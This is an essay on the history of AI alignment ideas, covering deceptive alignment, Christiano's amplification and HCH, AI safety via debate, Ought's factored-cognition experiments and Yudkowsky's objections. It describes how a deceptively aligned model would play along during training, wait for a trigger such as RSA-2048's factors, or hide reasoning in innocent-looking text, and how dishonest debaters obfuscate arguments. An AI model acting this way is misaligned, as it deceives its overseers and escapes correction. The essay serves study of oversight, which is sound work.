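The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues also describes a mesa-optimizer that works out what its training rewards and behaves as if it shared that goal, which they call *deceptive alignment*. Their example is a robot on a small grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. Its developers can modify it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B in the first run, they will change its objective and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it can go to B in the remaining three.

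The argument has several steps, and they rely on different parts of the picture of hidden search.

| Step | Needs learned search? | Needs an internal objective? | Needs opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training produces a mesa-optimizer | Yes, by definition | Yes, by definition | No |
| Its objective differs from the base objective but scores well in training | No, since habits can misfire too | Yes | No |
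| The objective covers what happens after later modifications | No | Yes | No |
| The system has a model of what training selects for | No | No | No |
| It expects the threat of modification to end | No | No | No |
| It plays along because this serves its objective better | It must compare options somewhere | Yes | No |
| Developers don't notice in time | No | No | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues state three of these as necessary conditions: an objective that extends beyond later modifications, a model of the selection process, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. The first has the least support. They wrote that it was unclear when training would encourage such an objective, and that the most likely case was a task that required planning across runs. A reviewer also thought this was the paper's weakest point.

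It is easier to believe that an agent would have a model of the selection process. An agent that forecasts the share prices of technology companies might need to read about AI research, and could learn from it how people train systems like itself. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a sensible reasoner gives some probability to almost anything stopping eventually, including the threat of modification. But the argument needs more than a tiny probability. The robot gives up one visit to B to make three later, and it would not do so for a one-in-a-million chance that the modifications will stop.

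If a system did meet all the conditions, ordinary training might not fix it. Its objective would no longer affect its behavior in training, so training would do little to change it. Testing would be difficult too. Hubinger repeated an example of Christiano's in which the system waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody can yet factor. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, so testers can't fake the signal.

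A deceptive system has to keep watching for its chance to defect, which uses computation that an honest one could put into the task. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a penalty on running time might therefore help, but that it could also backfire by favoring objectives that are quick to evaluate. For example, people avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts, whereas somebody who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out how a sore toe affects the chances of having children twenty years later.

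Only the last step in the table requires the system's reasoning to be opaque. If the system schemed in plain English, every earlier step would still hold, but its developers would have a chance to read the plan before the system carried it out.

### Does search on the page count?

Hubinger and colleagues didn't discuss models that reason by writing, and their definition doesn't settle whether such reasoning counts as internal search. A language model produces text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. If the "system" is a single pass, a comparison of routes that runs over two pages of text happens outside it and isn't internal search. The comparison is internal if the system also includes the text the model rereads, even though anyone can read that text. This broader reading fits the paper better. The paper's examples of designs likely to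 produce mesa-optimizers include neural Turing machines, networks that read from and write to a separate memory, and its definition doesn't require that memory to be illegible.

Millidge explicitly distinguished mesa-optimizers that form within one pass from those that form across many passes, where earlier passes leave information in the text for later ones to use. He thought the second kind would probably be hard to form in ordinary text prediction, but pointed out that the whole purpose of a scratchpad is to pass information forward. He described chain-of-thought prompting as drawing out a very basic form of direct optimization. He also noted that a model might hide extra information in innocent-looking words, so that the search would run through text that people could read without understanding it.

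In the 2021 interview, Hubinger considered language models, but he placed the search inside the model, before it produces any words. A model that has to continue a passage might come up with several possible continuations and select the best, much as a writer looks for the right word, and readers would see only the one it selected.

Hubinger and colleagues treated opacity as a limitation of the methods of their day. They wanted tools that could tell whether a network is optimizing and for what. They suggested that training might one day select networks by their inner workings as well as their results, though they considered this out of reach in 2019. They also worried that whatever did the selecting would have to be better at finding problems than the network was at hiding them.

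People can misunderstand even a readable system. Filan described a maze program with a variable called "my_utility", which holds the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer", which minimizes because of a programmer's mistake. Anyone going by the names would expect long paths, but the program finds the shortest. Hubinger concluded that overseers need to see what the parts of a system do, not just what they are called. A chain of thought raises the same difficulty, since it consists entirely of labels that the model has written for itself.

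For Hubinger, transparency mostly meant looking inside the network. He liked Chris Olah's proposal for "microscope AI", in which researchers train a model to make predictions, extract what it has learned and leave the decisions to people. The paper mentions Christiano's amplification only in passing. In a footnote, it appears as a possible way to build an overseer strong enough to inspect a network, and the conclusion warns that nobody could properly judge such schemes without knowing how hard inner alignment would be.

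## What was the proposal to build reasoning from small written steps?

Christiano designed amplification for a broader purpose than inspecting networks. People can train a machine by rating its work only while they can tell good work from bad, and he wanted supervision that would still work after the machine surpassed its supervisors. He began publishing on this in 2014, and the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists about 40 posts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, supported the blog with a grant. Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team, as Filan (2021) recounted in an interview with Christiano for AXRP.

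### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In December 2014 Christiano described an alternative to agents that rank outcomes. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this *approval-directed* behavior.

Arthur still compares candidate actions by a score, and one reader objected that this looked like the goal-directedness Christiano wanted to avoid. But Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate the next action, whereas AIXI plans for future rewards and so might threaten whoever gives them out. A threat might lead to higher ratings later, but Hugh would rate the threat itself badly, so Arthur wouldn't make it.

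Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh could instead rate crossing 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it will collapse, and rate the detour 0.999 either way because it takes only a little longer. The detour then has the higher expected rating, 0.999 to 0.99, so Arthur takes it.

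Christiano saw that Arthur might use goal-directed planning internally to predict the ratings. He suggested that Hugh's approval could govern the internal steps too, so that Arthur would do a calculation because Hugh would approve of doing it. This shifts supervision from results to steps, but only up to a point, because nobody approves every movement of data inside a chip.

In the same post, he doubted that developers could get an approval-directed agent from a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that behave well. Within about two years he changed his mind and was focusing on networks trained almost entirely by gradient descent. His later schemes therefore had to work with systems whose inner workings nobody had designed.

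### A person who can consult copies

If Arthur is much cleverer than Hugh, it may find a harmful action with a description that persuades Hugh. Christiano proposed letting Arthur help Hugh with the ratings. Hugh and Arthur together could then oversee a slightly more capable Arthur, which could help Hugh oversee the next one.

In January 2016 Christiano described an ideal version of this arrangement. Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the same machine. Christiano called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and credited Yudkowsky with suggesting a recursive acronym. If Amplify(H, X) stands for a person H who answers questions with the help of copies of X, then

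HCH = Amplify(H, HCH).

The equation doesn't guarantee an answer. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, his copies will do the same forever. He has to answer easy questions himself and split hard ones into easier ones. Christiano also accepted that when questions can lead back to themselves, several systems may satisfy the equation, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. One reader's example was an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.

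Another reader asked what ten levels of people could do if each had one day and ten questions. Together they would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a group might start without calculus and work out general relativity, at least if its members could pass each other references to long documents. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that each person would have only one day, which isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

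### Forty workspaces

A smaller tree shows what an overseer could read. Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better. Each worker gets a *workspace*, a page with one question where the worker can write sub-questions and, once those are answered, a reply. The worker at the top asks about usefulness, cost and risks. The worker given the cost question asks about construction, maintenance and disruption, and the worker given the construction question asks three more, which workers at the bottom answer without help.

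Splitting each question into three sub-questions, for three levels, produces 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workspaces. At ten minutes each, they take 400 minutes of work. Enough people working in parallel could finish in about 40 minutes, because any path from top to bottom passes through only four workspaces. Ten levels would need 88,573 workspaces and almost 15,000 hours of work.

Suppose the workers at the bottom report that the most similar line cost $40 million per kilometer, that the first design is 12 kilometers long, and that difficult ground will add 25%. The worker estimating construction costs uses these figures to calculate a total of $600 million. An auditor can read all 40 questions and answers, and might notice that the $40 million leaves out the stations. The auditor can then easily trace the mistake upward through the construction estimate, the cost comparison and the final verdict.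 The workers need to redo only those three workspaces and the faulty one.

The auditor can't read the private thinking that led a worker to write "25%". But each worker has only ten minutes and starts with nothing but the question, so a long hidden plan could pass from one workspace to the next only through the messages.

### Replacing the tree with a model

To avoid the cost of large trees, Christiano proposed *iterated distillation and amplification*. In the amplification step, a person answers a question with the help of several copies of a model. In the distillation step, a new or updated model learns to give the same answers quickly by itself. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, ran this as four processes at once, with H for the person and X for the model:

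1. H takes a question and writes a sub-question, which X answers. After a fixed number of sub-questions, H writes a final answer. The program saves the whole exchange.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H, so that the person has to do less work.
3. H′ and copies of X answer many more questions, and the program saves each question with its final answer.
4. X learns to predict the final answers from the questions alone.

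At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those. H can then split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. In symbols, Xₙ₊₁ ≈ Amplify(H, Xₙ). If every imitation were perfect, X would stand in for one workspace after the first round, 4 after the second, 13 after the third and all 40 after the fourth.

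The loop is much like AlphaZero's, with a person (H) and copies of X in place of the tree search. But AlphaZero also learns from who won the game, while amplification has no outside result to learn from. Its standard for a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies.

Once training ends, X takes the question about the transit system as input and outputs a design. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that X will generally not follow the same procedure. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They thought this flexibility was important because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient.

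Even during training, nobody writes out the full tree. Each exchange records one split, so the auditor sees the top question, three sub-questions, X's three answers and the verdict. In the full tree, 13 workspaces produced the answer about cost, but in training X gives that answer directly. The auditor could ask H to split the cost question again, but this would produce new reasons, which might not be the ones X used.

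A reader of an early account of the scheme asked why anyone would break reasoning into small steps only to throw the steps away. There seems to be little point for questions a person can already answer, but the steps help with harder questions, where nobody could otherwise produce a good answer for the model to imitate. Amplification used readable reasoning mainly to make training data, and the resulting model could be as opaque as any other network. Ought's researchers expected distillation to need further safeguards, including tools that would let the overseer examine the model's internals.

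### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles, using a short program in place of H. X was a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It received a set of facts, such as a list of links between points, and had to answer questions about them.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Times H was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k identical shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half, plus one if k is odd | 7,000 |
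| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for its group's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from x to y? | Find the first point on the path, ask for its distance to y, add one | 24,000 |
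| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 shuffles, H asks X where it is after six, then asks where six more shuffles take it from there, and looks up the last shuffle directly. X answers each question in a single step.

X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. That network needed tens of millions of correct answers, while H had to demonstrate how to split a problem only thousands of times. Christiano and colleagues expected the same advantage on realistic tasks, because splitting a problem is easier than solving it without help.

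Mistakes can build up because a final answer usually depends on several sub-answers. If three sub-answers are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time. In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next.

No people took part in the experiments, and the puzzles were chosen because exact rules exist for splitting them up. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. They were optimistic because the division of labor need not be efficient. The model can learn from ten copies working together even if they do only 10% better than one. They also pointed out that organizations often outperform individuals. But employees gain experience over years, while a worker in the tree has minutes. Ought, which soon ran trials with people, gave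 the example of a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has built up concepts by solving the earlier problems, and it was unclear how a group of newcomers could make up for lacking those concepts.

Yudkowsky raised a different doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, arguing that a system made of well-behaved parts need not behave well as a whole. Other researchers at MIRI took the scheme seriously. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, counted iterated amplification among the "major contenders". It is therefore hard to call the idea marginal among proposals for safe designs, whatever its effect on the arguments about danger.

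### Letting an opponent pick the step to check

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another way to use readable arguments in training. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by trying to win. In one example, an agent called Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and another called Bob recommends Bali. Alice says the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

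The full case for a destination would include every argument and every reply. A debate follows a single path through them, because each agent picks the reply it thinks strongest. In the transit tree, the judge might read only four of the 40 workspaces. If Alice had left the stations out of a figure, Bob would steer the debate to that figure.

Counting prime numbers shows how this can save work. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says four lie between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob challenges the second half. She then claims two between 9 and 12, and Bob challenges that. She claims one in 9–10, and finally that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and test one number out of 16. For a range of a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be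 enough.

Irving and colleagues compared this to a result in complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory problems require. They replaced the human with a judge that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. Alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. If one agent gives it a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP. If two agents play perfectly over many rounds, it can solve problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in many board games. They presented the result only as an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

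With people, the scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues tested a simple version without people or language. Agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see only a few. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is encouraging, but the agents couldn't falsify pixels, so the test doesn't show how well debate works when agents can write false sentences.

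An honest agent may also face too much work. Bob has to know the correct counts to catch Alice, and finding them for a large range takes a huge amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) used debate to outline an argument that an AI research agent wouldn't sabotage its company's work. The argument assumes, among other things, that an agent which debates well will be mostly honest, and it depends on research problems that were still open. The title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests that human judges may be another weak point.

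Debate puts no restrictions on how the agents work internally, and Irving and colleagues noted that a trained agent can answer without a debate. So the readable text is again produced mainly during training. The statements also don't have to reflect the agents' actual reasons. Bob might have chosen Bali for reasons he never mentions, but the judge can still use his point about expedited passports if it's true.

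### Agents made from language models

Christiano later said he had expected agents built from language models to work well, and cited a post he wrote in 2015 in support. In *Safe AI from question-answering*, an undated post on Arbital, he asks whether a box that only answers yes-or-no questions could be the basis of an efficient autonomous agent with human values. He assumes that the box's answers are never predictably worse than those of some reference person, and that its language is at least as expressive as mathematics. An agent built around such a box resembles Tallinn's "master" program, but Christiano treated it as a possible route to safety.

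His later description in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model* is closer to the transit tree. He defines language-model agents as systems in which people can understand both the tasks the parts do and the information they exchange. Such an agent keeps using its workspaces after training instead of compressing them into a single model. A commenter objected that this didn't fit the systems of the time, because splitting up tasks improved their performance on almost nothing. The commenter gave the example of Auto-GPT, an early program that had a language model set itself tasks.

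### Many short contexts or one long one

A reasoning model could also answer the transit question in a single chain of thought. A 12,000-word chain would contain as much text as 40 workspaces of 300 words each. In both cases, an overseer could find the $40 million and see what the system did with it.

A model writing a single chain can use everything it has written so far. If the cheaper design turns out to need a tunnel when the model reaches the risks, it can go back and revise the cost. In the tree, the worker on risks doesn't have access to what the worker on costs assumed, so someone higher up has to spot the conflict. Two workers may also need the same fact and each work it out separately. Christiano later concluded that he had overestimated the importance of splitting tasks compared with a single chain of thought.

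Isolation makes it easier to check where an answer came from. The worker who estimates the effect of difficult ground doesn't know which design the mayor prefers, so that preference can't influence the estimate unless it appears in the question. In a long chain of thought, anything earlier in the text can influence a later step, including a hint in the original request that the model never mentions. Anthropic's *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning* (2023) found that splitting questions this way made language models' written reasoning more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. But a worker can still misreport how it reached its own answer, and splitting a question more finely reduces this problem only by showing each worker less.

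## What did experiments with human participants find, and why did they change little?

Christiano and colleagues had tested amplification without people. To find out whether people could split up harder questions, researchers put them in the workspaces. Ought did most of this work between 2018 and early 2020, first with volunteers and later with paid contractors. A team at OpenAI ran debates between people during part of that period.

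### Reading tests in 90-second pieces

In 2018 Ought built Mosaic, a web app for trees of questions like the one about the transit system. By the middle of that year only single users had tried it, and Ought conceded that it should already have tested the idea with groups. Towards the end of the year, Ought ran seven one-hour group sessions online, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. In all but one session they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

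One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes. The groups needed at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought's team still felt confident that the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. Overall, the team called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and added that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

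Ought mostly learned how to run the sessions better. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so the team became more interested in limiting how much each worker could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also brought in people who had all the background information and could answer the duller sub-questions directly, so that the others could work on the parts that might show whether splitting questions up works.

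### Ten minutes each

In the relay experiments, from September to November 2018, a programmer worked on a problem for ten minutes and then handed the notes and code to someone new to the problem. All 40 problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical insight and a working program. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

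In December 2018 Ought reported 98 sign-ups, 281 turns, about 47 hours of work and four solved problems. The organizers later counted 103 volunteers and 48 hours, but still four solutions. The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code, which nobody found. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

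Four out of 40 is weak evidence that the method fails, because many of the problems didn't get much time. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some participants couldn't have solved the problems alone either, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working in the usual way. I would conclude only that strangers who pass on notes are probably slow at this, at least at first. Each player in the relay also inherited everything the earlier players had left, while a worker in Christiano's tree starts with one question.

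### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants build answers out of small pieces to having them judge finished answers piece by piece. *What we do and why* (2019) gives four reasons. If experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in reconstructing their answer from fragments. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. The trees needed to produce answers had also grown extremely large. Finally, a choice between two answers can be used to train a model that can't copy a human demonstration exactly.

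In the new experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one, but neither could falsify quotations. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each one, and a different judge had to pick the honest answer by the same procedure. This continued until a judge could decide without asking more questions.

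By October 2019, more than 60 people together were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments, and Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching a final answer. That tree of sub-questions was about as large as the transit tree, which looks manageable when written out.

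Ought had hoped that participants with rules and feedback would discover good ways of questioning the experts. Some tactics appeared, but many suited only this game. The team decided to design strategies itself and test them on very small trees first.

### Forty-nine arguments about films

Of these studies, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) measured its result most carefully. It tested whether people could judge an argument about a film review if each person saw only one step of the argument and never saw the review.

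An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using several subclaims and quotations to support each one. A second expert picked quotations that might undermine each step. One judge might see a single subclaim with its quotations and estimate how likely it was to be true. Another would estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were.

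An argument passed only if every step passed. To score a step, Ought took estimates from at least four judges and compared a percentile of those estimates with a threshold. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, and the step fails if the threshold is higher than that.

The study collected 2,722 judgments. Some judges saw only the claims, to check that people couldn't guess which were true. They couldn't, and got 20 of 51 right when asked to choose between true and false. Other judges saw either one layer of evidence, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, or the full version with two layers.

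| | Claim alone | One layer of evidence | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each column it chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. The last column covers the 49 arguments that had enough judgments for every step.

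Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so 69% is a modest improvement. It also depends on a strict rule. Under the best settings for two layers, the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, roughly one judge who gave a step less than 23% could cause the whole argument to be rejected. An argument of this kind received about 32 judgments, which helps explain why 14 of the 24 true claims failed.

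With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 60% and accuracy to 59%. With the median and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 55%. Ought chose its settings after seeing the data, so the figures in the table are close to a best case. The underlying problem was that judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, giving most steps an average above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought called the method brittle, although these arguments had only one to five steps.

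It did catch some bad arguments. Nine of the false claims rested on a step with a 25th-percentile rating below 25%, compared with one of the true claims. Ought reviewed the errors by hand and found that judges were especially bad at noticing missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and could not use one to show that evidence was missing.

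Missing context also misled judges. The words "kids" and "brats" led them to believe that a film was about high-school activists, when the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence against this was scattered through a review of up to 5,000 characters, but the rebuttal was limited to 200. True claims could fail for a similar reason. One reviewer showed approval through a whole paragraph about the heroine's bad days, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

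Christiano's theory predicts that more layers help, but this study couldn't confirm it. With about 50 arguments, the gap between 65% and 69% is too small to mean much, and some judges of two-layer arguments saw more text than any judge of the one-layer version. The experts also worked for Ought, knew the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited short trees.

### Debates about physics

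Irving and colleagues released a web interface in May 2018 so that people could try debate. More systematic trials took place at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, and Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described them in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The goal was for judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

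People could write freely in the first debates, and the debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. A dishonest debater could pretend not to understand a question, answer it with another question, or keep returning to the most persuasive part of the case. Barnes and colleagues responded by requiring debaters to state a few short claims, object to specific claims their opponent made, and spend the next round on a single objection.

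The liars then took advantage of ambiguity. It is hard to be precise about an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so a debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The team responded with *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of an earlier statement. The copy has no record of what came later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. People can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. Barnes and colleagues thought this helped.

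The researchers had planned to compare debate statistically with simpler ways of informing a judge, but dropped the plan so they could improve the rules faster. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a later experiment that included this comparison. Its organizers hired half of New York University's debate team and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a judge hears from one adviser who has a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer.

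The OpenAI team blocked one trick after another until it met one it couldn't block, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). Suppose a debater has to defend a false answer F. She picks a related claim A that neither side can settle and that has about an even chance of being true. She asserts that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is wrong, but her opponent can't tell which. She defends each assertion the same way, with new uncertain claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and only one is false.

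In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could steer the judge to Alice's mistake because he knew the correct counts. Here the honest debater knows only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge follows one path to the bottom, the chance of reaching the false assertion is 1 in 1,024.

Judges can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out partial honest arguments for two of their physics questions, and these already had 20 to 30 steps with much of the argument tree still unexpanded. A dishonest debater can insist that such an argument must contain an error she can't find, and the judge can't tell her from an honest debater who says the same about an obfuscated argument. Asking whether an argument matches the debater's real reasons doesn't help either, because an expert may know the answer through intuition built up over many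 problems and have to construct a quite different argument for a layperson.

Every step of an obfuscated argument can be in plain English, so readable steps alone don't protect the judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust only arguments small enough for spot checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. They expected the same difficulty in amplification, where a tree of questions might rely on some that the model can't answer, and nobody could tell without expanding the whole tree.

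I think this is the most important result of the human trials, though it rests more on arguments the researchers built than on measurement. Barnes and Christiano reported that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, one of the two researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically.

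### Why so few people changed their minds

This work had limited influence even though people in the field knew about it. People from MIRI had sat in the Mosaic sessions, and Christiano was on Ought's board, gave it money and publicly called it one of the most promising projects in AI alignment. Ought wasn't especially short of money either. In 2018 it received $525,000 from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, and $225,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

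The experiments probably changed little because their results gave outsiders little to react to. Ought described its 2018 trials as exploratory and said they weren't meant to provide substantial evidence either way. It published its findings mainly as updates on its own website and didn't prioritize writing up the relay in detail. The arguments about films averaged about four steps. Extending the transit tree to ten levels would take tens of thousands of workspaces, and Ought hoped only to reach a depth of five in the future.

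Some people doubted that small trials could settle anything. In 2022 a critic of factored cognition argued that the relay's outcome was predictable without running it, because companies have strong reasons to split up mental work and are still bad at it. For example, the critic said, a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together usually do worse than an owner who also knows the law. An engineer added that ten people can design something complicated only because they constantly explain things to each other, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

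A defender replied that copies of a model would have advantages over employees. They would be identical, which should reduce office politics, and designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. If each copy can ask two sub-questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organization of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, and nobody has experience with anything like that. But before anyone played, the defender had also expected the relay to go badly, guessing that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person. Both sides had predicted a poor result, so neither had much reason to reconsider when it came.

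The choice of tasks made this worse. The same defender thought Ought tended to choose tasks where success would support a case for safety, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook nobody in the group had read. Failure at something that difficult doesn't refute the theory. Choosing such tasks is a reasonable way to look for a breakthrough, but if none comes, the experiments provide very little evidence, and I can see why critics felt that no result would count against the idea.

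Small trials could still have tested whether extra layers improve judgments when every worker sees the same amount of text. The results would have interested both sides, and Ought listed such a test among its next steps. But after the film study and an announcement of $3.8 million in donations, the next research post on Ought's website introduced forecasting as a new focus, and the one after that introduced Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes academic papers. Barnes and Christiano also moved away from human trials. They wanted to know when to trust what a model has learned from data, and thought theory or experiments on models would be more informative.

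A reader of the film study later asked whether it was Ought's last work on factored cognition, and what had happened to the further experiments it had promised. By August 2022, when it answered questions from the public in its *AMA*, Ought was calling itself an applied AI lab. It had plenty of funding, including $5 million from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, according to figures recorded by Leo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. The team said it had designed Elicit around supervising how a system reasons, not only its results. It had therefore kept the principle but given the workers' jobs to language models. Asked whether anyone else was still researching factored cognition, one team member named two people who were interested, and another wasn't sure.

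## Why did Yudkowsky and others doubt that readable steps could carry powerful thought?

In March 2018, before Ought ran its first group sessions, Yudkowsky wrote down his objections to Christiano's amplification scheme, explaining why he expected small readable steps to fail at really difficult work. Christiano added replies. Some of the objections were about whether such a system could do hard things at all, and others were about whether it would be safe if it could. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing a plan Christiano didn't hold. His general complaint was that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but only by changing details in ways that seemed to make the other problems worse.

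### Clerks who can't read the messages

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows only English and answers messages in Chinese by following a huge set of rules. Yudkowsky assumed that the whole room could understand Chinese even though the person inside didn't, and pointed out that the person then has no influence on the replies, so their taste in food wouldn't affect what the room ordered for dinner.

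Christiano had once described a full tree of workers to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass messages around, none of them with any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name that by his account Christiano found amusing but perhaps not inappropriate. Yudkowsky argued that an agent's good intentions apply only to things the agent understands. If the tree works out something that no worker understands, the workers can't tell whether it serves a good purpose. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when to break them.

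Christiano replied that he wasn't counting on good parts to add up to a good whole. He thought a system goes wrong because particular optimization pressures push it that way. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimization, and repeat.

This objection is about safety, and Searle's Chinese room is an imperfect analogy for it. The clerk in the room can't read the symbols he handles, but Christiano's workers write to each other in a language they know, and an auditor who reads all 40 pages of the transit tree will understand more than any single worker did. The analogy holds only if hard problems force workers to pass on messages they don't understand. A model that writes one long chain of thought is in a better position than the clerk because it can reread everything. But its overseer may be in the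 clerk's position, able to follow each line of a long derivation without understanding what the whole is for.

### Calculus in a day

To show why hard problems would have this effect, Yudkowsky asked how copies of an agent could invent *Hessian-free optimization* if each copy knew arithmetic, ran for only a day, and could learn algebra in that time.

Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks. Gradient descent uses the slope of the error, and some faster methods also use the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table has a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods avoid writing it out by calculating only its effect on one direction at a time.

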